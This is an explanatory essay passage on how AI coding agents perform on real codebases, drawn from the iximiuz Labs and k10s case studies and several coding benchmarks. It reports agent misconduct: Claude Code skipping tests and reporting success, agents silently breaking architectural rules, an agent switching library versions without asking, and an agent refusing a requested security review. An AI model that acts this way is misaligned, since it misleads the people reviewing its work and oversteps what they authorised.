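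A second agent may catch what the first one missed, because models fail on different tasks. Wu and colleagues found that at least one of six agents succeeded on 44% of the tasks in their benchmark, while the best single agent succeeded on 25%. They take this as support for having one model review another. But reaching 44% would require somebody to tell which of the six solutions is secure, and all six agents failed on the other 56%. Kadam tested a reviewer agent directly and found that, in most comparisons, generating several versions and letting a program choose among them did at least as well with the same number of model calls.

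The second agent may also refuse. *Open models, open harnesses, open security* describes a team that asked Claude Code and Codex for a security review of its own open-source project. One stopped early and the other was going to hand the work to a less capable model, so the team used openly available models instead. A non-technical owner might not have known there was an alternative.

Even a perfect scanner would need a list of who the owner wants to see which data. In the shop, everyone should be able to see the selling prices, each customer should see only their own orders, and only staff should see what the shop pays its suppliers. If the database lets strangers read both kinds of price, a scanner can detect that two tables are open, but it can't identify which one is a leak without the manager's list. An agent could ask the manager who should see each table, then write and test the rules,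 so the manager would only have to answer questions that need no technical knowledge.

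## iximiuz Labs: product requests against implementation instructions on a production system

Unlike the owner of Moltbook, who accepted an agent's code without reading it, the developer who runs iximiuz Labs, a website with tutorials and online practice environments, proofread every change. An early 2026 account from iximiuz Labs describes a codebase of about 100,000 lines that had been in development for three years and that paying work depended on. In a single month, the developer, who has programmed professionally for over 15 years, added at least 50,000 more lines, most of them written by Claude Code.

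The account contrasts product requests with implementation instructions. A product request describes what the user should see or be able to do and leaves the implementation open, like the shop manager's "give returning customers 10% off". An implementation instruction also specifies where the code goes, how data is represented or which technique to use, for example "calculate the discount in the order service". On this codebase, product requests mostly failed and implementation instructions mostly succeeded, though one of the four examples goes against the pattern.

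### The author profile page

Authors on iximiuz Labs had only a link to an outside profile, such as a LinkedIn page. The developer wanted to give each author a public profile page and an internal dashboard for editing their details. The public page took a couple of prompts and about 30 minutes. For the dashboard, the developer wrote a detailed product request that covered its structure, behaviour and what authors could edit, but assumed nothing about the implementation. Claude Code wrote about 2,000 lines of code, and the dashboard worked when used. But when the developer read the code, they found about a dozen faults and called the implementation "dangerously flawed".

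One fault was in how the agent represented the data. The database stored each author's link in a single field, and the new page needed several labelled links. The agent sensibly replaced the single link with a labelled list, but gave the list two fields with almost the same name. The field whose name began with an underscore stored the new links in the database. The other was computed on demand, and returned the new links if there were any or converted the old one if there weren't. Code that read the stored field instead of the computed one would therefore find no links for an existing author until that author had saved new ones.

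The developer thought the conversion was clever and the pair of fields confusing, and expected Claude Code itself to be the first to mix them up. Mongoose, the library the site uses to access its database, lets a programmer attach a "getter" to a field, a small function that transforms the stored value whenever the software reads it. A getter would have been simpler because it could have converted old links without a second name. The developer considers this kind of change, like the shop's text prices, the most painful to undo.

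The agent also missed about 20% of the places that used the old field. The developer was fairly relaxed about this, perhaps because searching for the field's name would find the ones it missed.

The cross-site scripting flaw was more serious. A web address can begin with "javascript:" instead of "https:", and a browser that follows such a link runs whatever code comes after the colon. The agent's code displayed authors' links without checking for this, so any author could have planted one. iximiuz Labs builds its pages with Vue, a toolkit for web interfaces. According to Vue's security guidance, the server should clean such addresses before saving them, because a check in the web page comes too late.

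Unlike the other faults, the last one involved something the request had covered, since the developer had explicitly required that no two authors share a nickname. The usual way to guarantee this is a unique index, a database rule that rejects duplicates. But the existing authors had no nicknames yet. According to MongoDB, which makes the site's database, a unique index treats all missing values as the same empty value and allows only one, so creating the index fails if two or more authors lack nicknames. A programmer could give the existing authors nicknames first, or apply the rule only to records that have one. Claude Code did neither, skipped the tests that would have exposed the problem, and reported success.

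A more exact request would therefore have prevented only some of these faults. It could have specified the getter and the check on links, but the original request already included the nickname rule. A person who cannot read code could have caught the nickname fault by trying to register two authors with the same nickname, or by asking how many tests the agent had skipped. Trying out the site would not have revealed the duplicate field, because both the old and the new links appeared correctly on the page.

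### One correction at a time

To save effort, the developer then described all the faults and the required fixes in one prompt of 500 to 750 words and let the agent work through it alone. Almost none of the fixes were right. The agent partly repaired some faults and ignored others. The developer discarded the whole change and went through the faults one at a time, telling Claude Code explicitly what to do about each, and this time it performed very well.

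Other research gives some support for splitting the corrections. *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 31 language models on small programming problems with up to five additional instructions about the code, such as a maximum line length. In one version of the test, the model received the problem and all the instructions together. In the other, it solved the problem first and then received the instructions one by one. Models satisfied every instruction more often when they received them one by one, by 3 to 4.5 percentage points on everyday programming tasks and about 8 points on contest problems.

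However, the repeated edits broke more working code. With five instructions on the everyday tasks, the rate of correct solutions fell about 9% from its starting level when the instructions came one at a time, and about 6% when they came together. Someone who splits up corrections should rerun the tests after each one to see which correction caused a failure.

*Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) suggests why long lists of instructions go wrong. It tested general prompts, not coding, on one model from each of three companies. The models followed a single instruction about 96% of the time. With 20 instructions, the rate fell to 60% for Claude Sonnet, 43% for Gemini and 20% for GPT-5-mini, because the instructions interfered with one another. In one case, GPT-5-mini broke four of seven other instructions by following one to answer in JSON, a format for structured data. Corrections to code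 can interfere with one another in a similar way. For instance, removing the duplicate field changes the code that has to check the links.

Still, an advantage of 3 to 8 points is much smaller than the difference the developer saw. The second attempt also started from code without the agent's earlier mistakes, and the developer may have explained each technique more fully. Nobody tested these changes separately, so the fresh start or the clearer instructions may have helped as much as the splitting did.

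The profile page and dashboard took two full working days. The developer estimates at least a week to write them by hand.

### The dashboard: two components that could not share data

In the second example, a pane in the site's dashboard showed a list, such as tutorials, with a row of sub-tabs for filtering it. The developer wanted the sub-tabs to stay at the top of the screen while the rest of the page scrolled. To do this, the agent had to separate the filter from the list and put them in different parts of the page.

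Vue pages are built from nested components, each of which normally manages its own data. A parent can pass data to the components directly inside it, but two components side by side have no such connection. This didn't matter in the old pane, where a single component fetched the tutorials, held the filter and displayed the list. After the agent split that component up, a click on "drafts" in the filter bar had to change a list that belonged to another component.

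Claude Code first made two sibling components with a shared parent that fetched the tutorials and passed them down. This was a reasonable reading of the request's wording, but it didn't solve the layout problem. The change was meant to move the filter bar and the list apart, and they still had to sit inside the same parent. A parent that enclosed both new positions would have been several levels higher, and the data would have had to pass through every component in between, including ones that didn't use it. Vue.js' *Provide / Inject* calls this "props drilling".

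The developer deliberately explained none of this and told the agent to carry on. The agent then tried the remedy that the Vue guide recommends for props drilling. A component can "provide" data, and any component nested inside it, at any depth, can "inject" that data directly, so the components in between need not pass it on. But the provider must enclose every component that uses the data. Here, the provider would have been almost at the top of the whole application, just to connect a filter to a list. The agent could not get this to work, and the developer would not have wanted it anyway.

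Then the developer asked for a composable that would connect the filter and the list wherever they were on the page. In Vue, a composable is a function that keeps data and the rules for changing it outside the components, and any component can call it. Claude Code finished the change in minutes.

The name alone doesn't guarantee the right result. Vue.js' *Composables* warns that each component normally gets its own copy of the data, so a click in the filter bar would change one copy while the list kept reading the other. Vue.js' *State Management* shows that the programmer has to create the data outside the function to share it. Anyone who clicked a filter would notice if the data weren't shared, but they might not notice a badly placed provider, because it can work perfectly.

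The developer credits years of experience with Vue for knowing what to ask for, and doubts that a vague request to split a component and make one half sticky will ever be enough. The example doesn't quite establish this, because the developer withheld both the solution and the reason the first attempt failed. A person with architectural understanding could have told the agent that the two parts needed to share data without a common parent nearby and let it choose the technique, but the developer didn't try this.

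The existing code may also have misled the agent. For historical reasons, much of the site fetches and displays data in the same component, and the developer observes that agents copy whatever patterns they find, good or bad.

### The catalogue: a branch in place of a loop

Redesigning a catalogue page looked easier. The developer wanted the sidebar on the left and the search box in its own horizontal bar. A product request for the whole change failed, so the developer divided it into four steps, which made it easier to see where Claude Code failed. It moved the sidebar and separated the search box without trouble, and partly succeeded in making the bar horizontal. It could not make the bar stay in place on phones, even with a tool that let it inspect the page in a browser.

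The page also had to show three collections of material: the site's own, the independent authors' and the community's. At the time, the server supplied only two. The agent wrote an if/else branch to choose between two collections instead of a loop that could handle any number. It also removed the independent authors' collection from the page, because the server did not seem to support it. The developer had to insist that the agent restore the collection and extend the server.

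Anyone who knew what the page should contain would have spotted the missing collection. The branch is harder to notice because, if someone extended it to cover the third collection, the page would look right until the site added a fourth. To prevent this, a person has to use domain knowledge to say that the number of collections may change. The sales manager in the shop could say the same about its product categories without knowing how to program.

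Reworking this catalogue took a full day of back-and-forth. The agent then converted five similar ones "by analogy" in about 30 minutes, a job that would have taken the developer another day. The agent's tendency to copy existing code helped here because the codebase now contained an example the developer had checked.

### The storage client: a precise task that failed

According to the developer's theory, the next task should have been the easiest. iximiuz Labs keeps snapshots of its users' practice machines in an online storage service. Its code used a library made for Amazon S3 and worked equally well with a cheaper Cloudflare service that accepts the same requests. The developer now wanted the code to work with Google Cloud Storage too. It needed only four operations, and the agent could check its work with fast, thorough acceptance tests that already existed.

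Claude Code gave up after about 30 minutes. Google's service accepts Amazon-style requests, but not exactly as the current version of Amazon's library sends them. The agent had tried to switch to an older version without asking, which the developer would have refused. Encryption was also an obstacle because the site encrypts each snapshot with its own key and sends the key in headers, which are labelled lines at the start of a request. Google uses different labels from Amazon, and the library offers no way to change them.

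The developer responded with an implementation instruction, telling Claude Code to hide the storage service behind a small interface with the four operations, keep Amazon's library for Cloudflare and write a separate client for Google. Claude Code reorganized the code perfectly and almost at once. It then spent another half hour failing to write the client, because it could not work out how to sign the requests to prove to Google that they came from a holder of the secret key. OpenAI's Codex failed at the same point. ChatGPT said that Google did not support this kind of encryption, although the developer had taken care not to suggest that answer.

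The encryption was possible, and Google Cloud's documentation lists the headers to send with a customer's own encryption key. But the developer had never used Google's storage or signed such requests by hand, and could not easily judge the agents' claim that the encryption was impossible. Acceptance tests did not help, because they can show that a client works but not that a working client is impossible.

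The next day, the developer dropped the encryption requirement and asked for a simpler client. Claude Code soon wrote one that passed most of the tests, apart from those for encryption. The developer still suspected that Google supported encryption and asked the agent to add it to the working client, which took a few minor changes.

The agent could solve each problem separately, though it had failed when given both at once. Dividing the work helped here, as it had with the profile page, even though the original task was neither vague nor large. The developer could divide it without reading Google's documentation or knowing how to sign a request, but had to know that storage would work without the encryption. A less stubborn person might have accepted the first answer and given up on Google, or left the snapshots without their own keys.

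The developer spent a full day running agents, reading their output and studying documentation. The developer thinks that someone who already knew Google's service could have delivered the feature with an agent in under an hour, and that writing the client by hand would have taken a week. The developer had fifteen years of programming experience and a thorough grasp of the codebase, but lacked knowledge of this outside service.

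### The developer's review routine

The developer usually runs a single agent, partly because two agents working in the same test environment interfere with each other. The developer also wants to proofread every change for consistency with the rest of the system, and cannot keep more than one problem in mind at once. A second agent gets only small jobs, such as fixing tests the developer knows well.

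The developer also found that large assignments produced unusable results, while very small ones took more work to set up and check than they saved. When a large change has many faults, the profile page suggests discarding it and starting again in separate steps. If the reviewer patches it instead, the agent may copy the poor code it left behind.

The developer warns that changing data formats is especially dangerous. A reviewer short of time could start with the parts of a diff that alter what the database stores, and ask what will happen to existing records. A reviewer who asked this would have noticed both the duplicate field and the missing nickname rule.

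Written rules do not replace this reading. Claude Code duplicated code despite explicit instructions not to, and the developer says no amount of rules or planning documents makes an agent reliable when left alone on a production system. The developer of another program, k10s, went seven months without reading the code.

Reading 50,000 lines in a month of 20 eight-hour working days means 2,500 lines a day, or about 12 seconds per line for reading, writing prompts and everything else. Some of the code was repetitive, like the five converted catalogues, and an experienced reader can go through such code quickly. But nobody can study every line at this speed, and proofreading this way depends on knowing the system well enough to see where a fault is likely.

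Most of the time savings were also smaller than the developer's general claim that agents work 10 to 100 times faster when a person knows exactly what to ask for. The developer estimated that work on the profile page went at least two and a half times as fast as by hand, and work on the storage client about five times as fast. Only the copied catalogues went more than ten times as fast, taking half an hour instead of a day.

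### What has changed since

This is one expert developer's account of a few tasks, written partly out of annoyance at claims that anyone can now build anything. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex, models from late 2025. Current models might well write the composable without being asked. METR's week-long tasks do not settle the matter, because few tasks in a three-year-old codebase are as self-contained.

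*When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on work closer to the author dashboard. Its benchmark, PACE-Bench, consists of 43 changes to mature company codebases. The median change was 1,465 lines across 15 files. For each change, the agent received a full product requirements document describing what the company wanted, then worked without further help. A language model judged the result against criteria that experts had checked.

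GPT-5.6 Sol did best, averaging 78 out of 100 with credit for partly met requirements, but it delivered a complete change in only six of the 43 cases. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 62 and completed three. The benchmark did not include the newer Claude Fable 5.1. Across the eight main models, 72% of the lost credit came from unfinished features and missing connections to the rest of the system, such as a new component that works but that nothing in the software calls.

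In PACE-Bench, the size of a change had almost no bearing on the score, while the share of requirements the document left unstated mattered more. The eight models averaged 75 when they had to infer less than a quarter of the requirements and 57 when they had to infer more than half. This fits the developer's experience with product requests, although PACE-Bench did not give agents the same task as both a product request and implementation instructions. Another benchmark, SWE-RPG, measures how often agents miss structural requirements.

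To supply the missing background, Liu and colleagues also gave one model, Qwen3.7-Max, various kinds of documentation about the codebase on 28 of the tasks. The average score changed by between −1.5 and +0.7 points, too little to count as an effect. This is consistent with the developer's low opinion of such documents, though stronger models might make better use of them.

The benchmark's tasks came from records of real work in which developers discussed a change with an agent until they accepted it. In 32 of the 43 cases, the user added clarifications after the initial request. The accepted changes averaged 98 on the same scale, 20 points above the best unaided agent. That gap probably exaggerates what the conversations contributed, because Liu and colleagues derived the criteria partly from the accepted changes.

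## k10s: seven months of development without reading the code

The developer of k10s, a dashboard for clusters of computers that share work, read almost none of the code changes, unlike the developer of iximiuz Labs, who proofread every one. *I'm going back to writing code by hand* (May 2026), dropbox_miner's post in the project's log, describes seven months of asking Claude for features and releasing them unread. The developer made 234 commits over about 30 weekends, glanced at the diffs, and tested only the steps a user takes when nothing goes wrong.

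Then the developer asked for another view, a screen that shows one kind of information about the cluster. Claude produced it at once and it worked, but the other views broke. The developer finally read the code and found that the faults were in placement, data representation and the timing of background work.

### One structure for every view

One file had grown to 1,690 lines. In it, a single data structure held the state of every view, including its rows, the selected row and any filter. Programmers call such a structure a "god object" because almost everything in the program depends on it.

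Because the views shared the structure, the program had to clear one view's data before showing the next, and it did this in nine scattered pieces of code. Suppose a new view lets people filter machines by processor type and keeps the filter in the shared structure. If one of the nine resets doesn't clear the filter, the new view still works, but a user who moves on to the list of jobs sees an empty screen because no job matches a processor type. An agent that remembered each reset 95% of the time would update all nine only 63% of the time (0.95⁹ ≈ 0.63).

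Trying out the program is unlikely to catch this. With six views, there are 30 ways to switch between them (6 × 5), and a seventh view adds 12 more. Someone who opens the new view once has tested only one of those 12. If each view kept its own state, there would be no leftover state to clear.

A person who cannot read code could still have noticed the file growing, because any code editor shows a file's length. Some tools also display structural change directly.

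### Rows without labels

k10s stored each row of a table as a plain list of text, so the code could identify a value only by its position. Imagine that the dashboard lists machines and marks one as idle when position 3, the number of running jobs, is "0". Someone then asks for a column showing the number of processors, and the agent inserts it after the status.

| Position | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
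| 1 | node-7 (name) | node-7 (name) |
| 2 | ready (status) | ready (status) |
| 3 | 0 (running jobs) | 64 (processors) |
| 4 | 120 GB (free memory) | 0 (running jobs) |
| 5 | | 120 GB (free memory) |

The code that detects idle machines still reads position 3, which now contains "64", so it stops marking node-7 as idle. The program doesn't crash, because position 3 still contains text. The compiler, which translates source code into a runnable program and rejects some mistakes, accepts the change for the same reason. The new column looks right, so the person who asked for it approves.

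With named fields, the code would look up "running jobs" by name and get the right number wherever the column appeared on the screen. If somebody later renamed the field, the program would not compile until they had updated every use of the old name.

### Data that changes while the screen is drawn

A dashboard has to keep fetching data, and it does so in the background to keep the screen from freezing. In k10s, this background work changed data that the drawing code was still using. Suppose the drawing code is halfway through a list of 50 machines when the background work replaces it with a list of 40. When the drawing code reaches row 41, which no longer exists, the program may crash. Programmers call this a data race because the outcome depends on which code accesses the data first.

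Data races are hard to find by hand because they depend on timing. If the dashboard refreshes every five seconds and one refresh in 1,000 collides with the drawing of the screen, a developer who watches for two minutes has about a 2% chance of seeing a collision. A user who leaves the dashboard open for an eight-hour day should expect five or six collisions in 5,760 refreshes. The usual fix is to have background work send its results as messages and let only one part of the program change what the screen displays.

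The developer is now rewriting k10s from Go into Rust, partly because Rust's compiler would have rejected the data race. Go "reads fine whether the architecture is good or bad", according to dropbox_miner, who has also written more Rust and can sense when something in it is wrong. Rust would not have prevented the other two faults, since a Rust program can just as easily keep everything in one structure and its rows in unlabelled lists.

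### Why every request looked successful

Each request was for one feature, and the developer checked that feature. The smallest edit that lets the agent satisfy such a request is often a small addition to an existing structure. One such edit does little harm, but the next one builds on it.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured how this accumulates. It tested 15 models on 36 problems, each with three to eight stages. At every stage, the agent received a new requirement and had to extend its own code without any record of the earlier conversation. The requirements described only what the program should do, much like product requests.

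Their main measure, structural erosion, is how much of a program's complexity is concentrated in a few overgrown functions. They weight each function by the number of independent paths through it, multiplied by the square root of its length in lines. Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with more than ten paths. For example, a function with 20 paths and 100 lines has a weight of 200. Ten functions, each with 4 paths and 25 lines, have a combined weight of 200, so a program made up of all eleven has an erosion of 0.5.

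Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of the histories of 473 open-source Python projects. It averaged 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in those projects. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. The agents' programs also failed more visibly than k10s did, since even the best model, GPT-5.5, passed every test at only 14.8% of the stages.

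Telling the agents to avoid bad habits lowered GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, which is better than the open-source average, but the share of stages at which it passed every test fell to 9.2%. In most cases erosion also kept rising from its lower starting point. The longest problem had eight stages, while k10s had 234 commits, so a better start may only have postponed its problems.

An unread codebase can also fill up with duplicates instead of growing one structure that does everything. Willison, in *After months of coding with LLMs*, quotes Alberto Fortin, an experienced developer who used AI tools in 2025 to rewrite a system in a language and with a database that were new to him. Fortin had looked at the results but not reviewed the code. When he read it, he found two services in the same folder with similar names and nearly the same job. One called a parameter "WebAPIprovider"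 and the other called it "webApi". The same method appeared in several files, and different parts of the program loaded the same configuration file in different ways. Fortin compared it to the work of ten fairly junior developers who could not see each other's work. He now writes the plan himself, and often the first draft of a function too.

### Why the agent could not restructure it

Several people in the Hacker News discussion of k10s asked why Claude could not tidy up the code. The developer, dropbox_miner, had tried that first. Claude explained the codebase and its architecture well, but three or four attempts to restructure it all failed. So much of the code depended on the shared structure that moving one piece disturbed others, and each attempt left faults that were harder to debug than the original mess. Each attempt also used up dropbox_miner's daily Claude allowance before the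 program was stable again.

A restructuring has to preserve every behaviour that matters, including those nobody wrote down, such as the meaning of position 3, whereas an explanation can leave out details and still be useful. One commenter suggested that good tests would have reduced the risk, which seems right, since the developer had checked only the expected path.

Clear rules do not replace such tests. Another programmer in the discussion had an automatic check that allowed certain database queries only in one folder, and asked an agent to move any that were elsewhere. The agent's changes passed the check, but some of the rewritten queries returned different results, for instance because the agent had misunderstood why a query limited or sorted its rows. Further agent reviews found more of these errors, but the result was still not trustworthy. The programmer went back to using a codemod,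 a small program that makes the same edit everywhere by fixed rules. AI could write the codemod, and the programmer could check one set of rules instead of hundreds of edits.

Restructuring can be quick for someone who reads the code. *Some thoughts on LLM coding*, an early 2026 essay, describes a private application for preparing collections of images. Its half dozen functions for displaying pages did nearly the same job, but the model had organized each one slightly differently. The model failed to merge them, apparently because those differences hid what they had in common. The owner merged them by hand in under an hour, which left a tenth of the code and made the next half dozen pages trivial to add. That application was much less tangled than k10s, whose developer chose to start again.

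### Designing first, then writing the rules down

For the rewrite, the developer designs the parts before Claude writes any code. The design specifies what each part is responsible for, what messages the parts exchange and which part may change the data. The developer then puts these decisions into the instruction file as invariants, such as "Views do NOT access other views' state". Similar rules address the other two faults by requiring rows to have named fields and forbidding background work from changing displayed data directly.

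dropbox_miner insists on this order, because the instruction file can only pass on a design that somebody has already made. The original mistake, in this view, was to expect Claude to make coherent structural decisions across 30 sessions without one. Designing this way takes architectural understanding, but the person need not read every line.

One commenter doubted that anyone would have thought of these rules at the start of a project, since they respond to mistakes Claude had already made. That is largely true of k10s, whose developer learned them from the failed version. But two of the rules, giving each view its own state and naming the fields, are general enough to apply to the next project, and an experienced programmer would probably have asked for both on the first day.

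### Do agents follow instruction files?

Agents follow simple, mechanical instructions well. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on tasks from real projects, with and without instruction files. When the file mentioned the package tool uv, agents used uv 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file didn't mention it. But files written by the projects' developers raised the rate of solved tasks by only 2.4 percentage points, which could be chance, and increased costs by up to 19%. Overviews of the codebase did not help agents find the relevant files sooner.

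We can learn little from these results about invariants like those in k10s, because a task counted as solved if its tests passed, and tests can pass even when the code is badly organized. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) studied whether agents followed individual instructions. They collected instruction files from public projects and the commits that agents made while those files were in effect. They had a language model write a small program to check each instruction, then ran these programs on the commits.

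They could check 2,053 instructions this way. On average, agents complied 59.8% of the time, but few instructions were near that average. Agents followed 54.4% of the instructions in every relevant commit and 37.3% in none. They complied less with instructions about architecture than with most others, at 38.2%, but there were only 40 of these and the difference could be due to chance.

The measurements are rough. Half the instructions had three relevant commits or fewer, and about a quarter had only one, so their compliance rate could only be 0% or 100%. When the researchers inspected 94 of the checking programs, only 71% checked what the instruction required. A common mistake was to treat an example in the instruction as a literal requirement, which would make a compliant agent look disobedient. Other programs overstated compliance by reporting it when they had found no evidence either way.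 Still, given the split, after adding a rule the person can check whether the next few changes follow it, because an agent that ignores a rule at first may always ignore it.

Whether a rule requires or forbids something may also matter. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) tested three rules that required an action and five that forbade one during long troubleshooting sessions. As the sessions went on, models kept following the requirements but increasingly broke the prohibitions. The difference was significant in three of the four models with detailed results and absent in the fourth. This matters for k10s because its rule about views is a prohibition. A user might see the agent obey a visible rule, such as starting each message with a status line, and wrongly assume it is still obeying the rest. Shorter sessions should help,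 since the agent receives the instruction file again at the start of each one.

It is more dependable to have a program enforce the rules. *ContextCov* (2026) turns instructions into automatic checks. It maps the dependencies between parts of a codebase and alerts the agent immediately if a change breaks the intended layers or puts a file in the wrong place. Such a check could enforce the k10s rule that one view must not use another's state, provided that the views are in separate files. Other rules depend on what the code is for. For example, if an agent adds a way to save users' preferences when another component already stores similar settings, the dependency map may not show a problem. *ContextCov* uses a language model to judge such cases and issue warnings, so a person still has to decide whether each warning is right.

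### When a feature clashes with a rule

A programmer in the Hacker News discussion raised a different problem, which remains even if agents follow every rule. Eventually, someone will want a feature that conflicts with an invariant. They can drop the feature, add it awkwardly within the rule, or change the rule because they now see it is wrong. Often only one of these is right, and the commenter thinks current models choose among them no better than chance. Human programmers usually complain when a rule forces them to write something absurd, but agents tend to write it without comment, so a person who does not read the code will not find out. The commenter had tried telling agents to stop and ask when a rule caused trouble, but they often carried on anyway.

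In k10s, for example, someone might want to select a machine in one view and see only that machine's jobs in another. The second view then needs data that belongs to the first. An agent could technically follow the rule by having the first view write the selection to a file and the second read it back. It would be better to make the selection belong to the whole program, which would pass it to both views.

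*Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (Canedo, 2026) reports such a clash in an experiment. Agents had to build a task-management system from a written architecture that prohibited the task, comment and notification services from calling one another directly. But when someone commented on a task, the notification had to go to the task's assignee, and the comment service did not have that information.

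Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled this very differently from one attempt to the next. Sometimes it intercepted messages or resent them with the missing information added, and sometimes it broke the rule without saying so. In the best attempts, the component that receives requests looked up the assigned person and passed the name along when the comment was created, which followed the rule without a convoluted workaround. So the commenter is too pessimistic to the extent that a capable model can find a clean solution, but the owner could not have told from the working feature which solution the model had used.

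Some of the best attempts included code comments that referred to the written reasons for the architecture. All the agents received those reasons, so having them does not guarantee a good result. But including them takes little effort, and a reason such as "views do not share state, because leftovers from one view broke another" at least identifies the problem an agent's workaround must not bring back.

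The developer, dropbox_miner, did not answer this objection directly. When asked about the instruction file more generally, dropbox_miner admitted not knowing whether the approach would still work as the project grew. The developer also agreed with another commenter that Claude Opus 4.7 consults the user much more than earlier models did, which would help if it did so when a rule and a request conflict. The longer-term plan is to describe these design preferences to agents well enough that the developer no longer needs to be involved, but then nobody would notice when an invariant needs changing.

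### A small module left unread on purpose

Reading the code is not always worth the trouble. In early 2026, the programmer Julio Merino built ticket.el without looking at its code, as an experiment. The module displays a project's to-do items and their dependencies in the text editor Emacs. Merino does not know Elisp, the language it uses, and would not have written the module without AI. A basic version was ready within minutes, and Merino improved it by trying it out and reporting what failed.

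The agent wrote tests, but they could pass while a feature was broken in the real editor. Most of the faults were broken keyboard shortcuts, which Merino noticed when pressing the keys. Merino assumes the code is poor but doesn't mind, because the module works and nobody plans to build anything larger on it. The to-do items are plain text files that a separate tool manages, so if the module became impossible to repair, Merino could delete it and keep the items.

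k10s was a weekend project too, but it had many views that could interfere with one another, and seven months of changes that each built on the last. Merino has seen agents duplicate code instead of sharing it, as Fortin did, but in a small module there is less to duplicate and little reason to go back and change the copies. The arrangement has a cost even so. Merino learned no Elisp from the project and would be stuck if the agent were.

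A small program can grow large without anyone deciding that it should. A good time to stop and decide whether the program is disposable is when a request for one feature first breaks another that seemed unrelated. If the program isn't disposable, the owner needs to find out what the two features share before asking for a third.

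## SWE-RPG: what agents miss when a request leaves out structure and data details

Many of the faults at iximiuz Labs and in k10s came from decisions the request had left open, such as how to store an author's links or which part of a program should hold a filter. Each of those accounts covers one developer and one codebase. *SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same kind of omission in 163 real changes to 31 Python and Java projects, and found that unstated requirements were the most common reason agents failed.

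### What the requests left out

Each task starts with a request filed with the project. Of these, 113 are for bug fixes and 50 are for new features. The agent receives the request and the codebase as it stood before the developers made the change. Tests then check that the agent's change works and doesn't break existing behaviour. The codebases average about 270,000 lines, while the developers' changes average only 57, so choosing where to make the change is a large part of the work.

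The requests averaged 301 words, but on average each left out about 4.5 things the agent needed to know. Zhou and colleagues decided what counted as an omission by interviewing ten experienced engineers at large technology companies. They asked what the engineers need to know before they start and which gaps most often lead to wrong code. From the answers they drew six categories, which the examples below apply to the online shop.

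| Category | Example of an open question | Average per task |
|---|---|---|
| Functional intent | Does the discount cover the delivery charge? | 1.21 |
| Interfaces and protocols | What does the order service send back to the phone app? | 0.99 |
| Technical context | Which version of the database does the shop run? | 0.72 |
| Business semantics | When does a customer count as returning? | 0.60 |
| Data-structure semantics | Is a price a number or text, and can it be missing? | 0.54 |
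| Code structure and naming | Which component calculates what a customer pays? | 0.47 |

Omissions about placement fall mostly in the last row, and those about data representation mostly in the row above it. Together, the two rows account for about one omission per task, or 22% of the total.

A language model compared each request with the discussion around it and the finished change, then wrote questions that the request did not answer, along with their answers. Two of the researchers reviewed them all. The agents never saw the questions, which the researchers used afterwards to check what each agent had worked out.

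### A fix for one file format

One task comes from OpenRefine, a program for cleaning up tables of data. OpenRefine imports text files that separate columns with commas or tabs. Users can tell it to keep spaces at the beginning and end of a cell, but it removed them from tab-separated files anyway. A cell containing "  north", indented to mark it as a subheading, became "north".

The request described this fault but didn't say whether the fix should apply to every format that uses separators, all of which the same component reads. According to the reference answer, the fix must affect only tab-separated files, and comma-separated files must behave exactly as before. The developers' fix added two lines to the branch of the code that reads tab-separated files, telling the library that splits the text to keep leading and trailing spaces.

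An agent that missed this limit might change code that both formats share. The person who reported the fault would import a tab-separated file, see the spaces and approve the change. Unless an existing test caught the problem, somebody else might find weeks later that "Paris " from a comma-separated file no longer matched "Paris" in another table.

The answer determines where the code should go, but a person can answer without knowing the codebase. Anyone who imports both kinds of file can say whether the comma-separated ones should change.

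### What the agents worked out

Zhou and colleagues tested Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, each with six models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and MiniMax M3. Each of the 18 combinations attempted every task twice. They resolved 31.5% of the tasks on average, ranging from 17.8% for Codex with MiniMax M3 to 49.7% for OpenCode with Kimi K3. Stronger models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were not tested and would probably do better, so the reasons for failure are more useful here than the overall rate.

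Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read the record of each failed run alongside the reference answers and identified the earliest stage where the agent went wrong. Misunderstood requirements accounted for 24.5% to 46.0% of all runs, depending on the combination. Faulty plans accounted for 5.5% to 17.8%, and faulty code for 7.4% to 37.4%. This method favours the early stages, because an agent that misread the request and also wrote bad code counts only as having misread the request. People who classified 50 of the failures themselves agreed with the model on 46.

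Agents with similar success rates can fail for different reasons. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, Codex resolved 40.5% of the tasks and Claude Code 39.3%. Claude Code misunderstood the requirements in 40.5% of its runs, compared with 26.4% for Codex, which more often understood them but wrote faulty code. With this model, a Claude Code user would gain more from stating requirements fully, and a Codex user from testing.

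The judging model also checked whether each omitted detail appeared anywhere in an agent's record. All three agents did best on details about the intent and scope of the change. Claude Code recovered 54.2% of the details about code structure and naming, its lowest score in any category. Codex recovered 42.0% of those and 41.9% of the details about data-structure semantics. When a request leaves out details of these two kinds, these agents miss roughly half of them.

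A similar comparison with a reference plan shows the agents doing worse as the decisions become more detailed.

| Agent | Where to edit | How to make the change | What to preserve and how to verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 79.7% | 64.5% | 41.6% |
| Codex | 65.6% | 49.0% | 37.1% |
| OpenCode | 43.8% | 31.1% | 24.8% |

These percentages probably depend partly on how much each agent writes down, since an agent can edit the right file without discussing it. OpenCode has the lowest figures in this table, yet it resolved slightly more tasks than the other two agents. The decline from left to right is more convincing than the differences between agents because it appears in all three.

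Another weakness is that the model that wrote the reference answers had seen the finished change, so some of the "requirements" may be choices that another competent programmer would have made differently. Since the tests check behaviour, an agent can also resolve a task while ignoring the project's structure. SWE-RPG therefore shows that agents often overlook structural details, but it doesn't measure how much trouble each oversight causes later.

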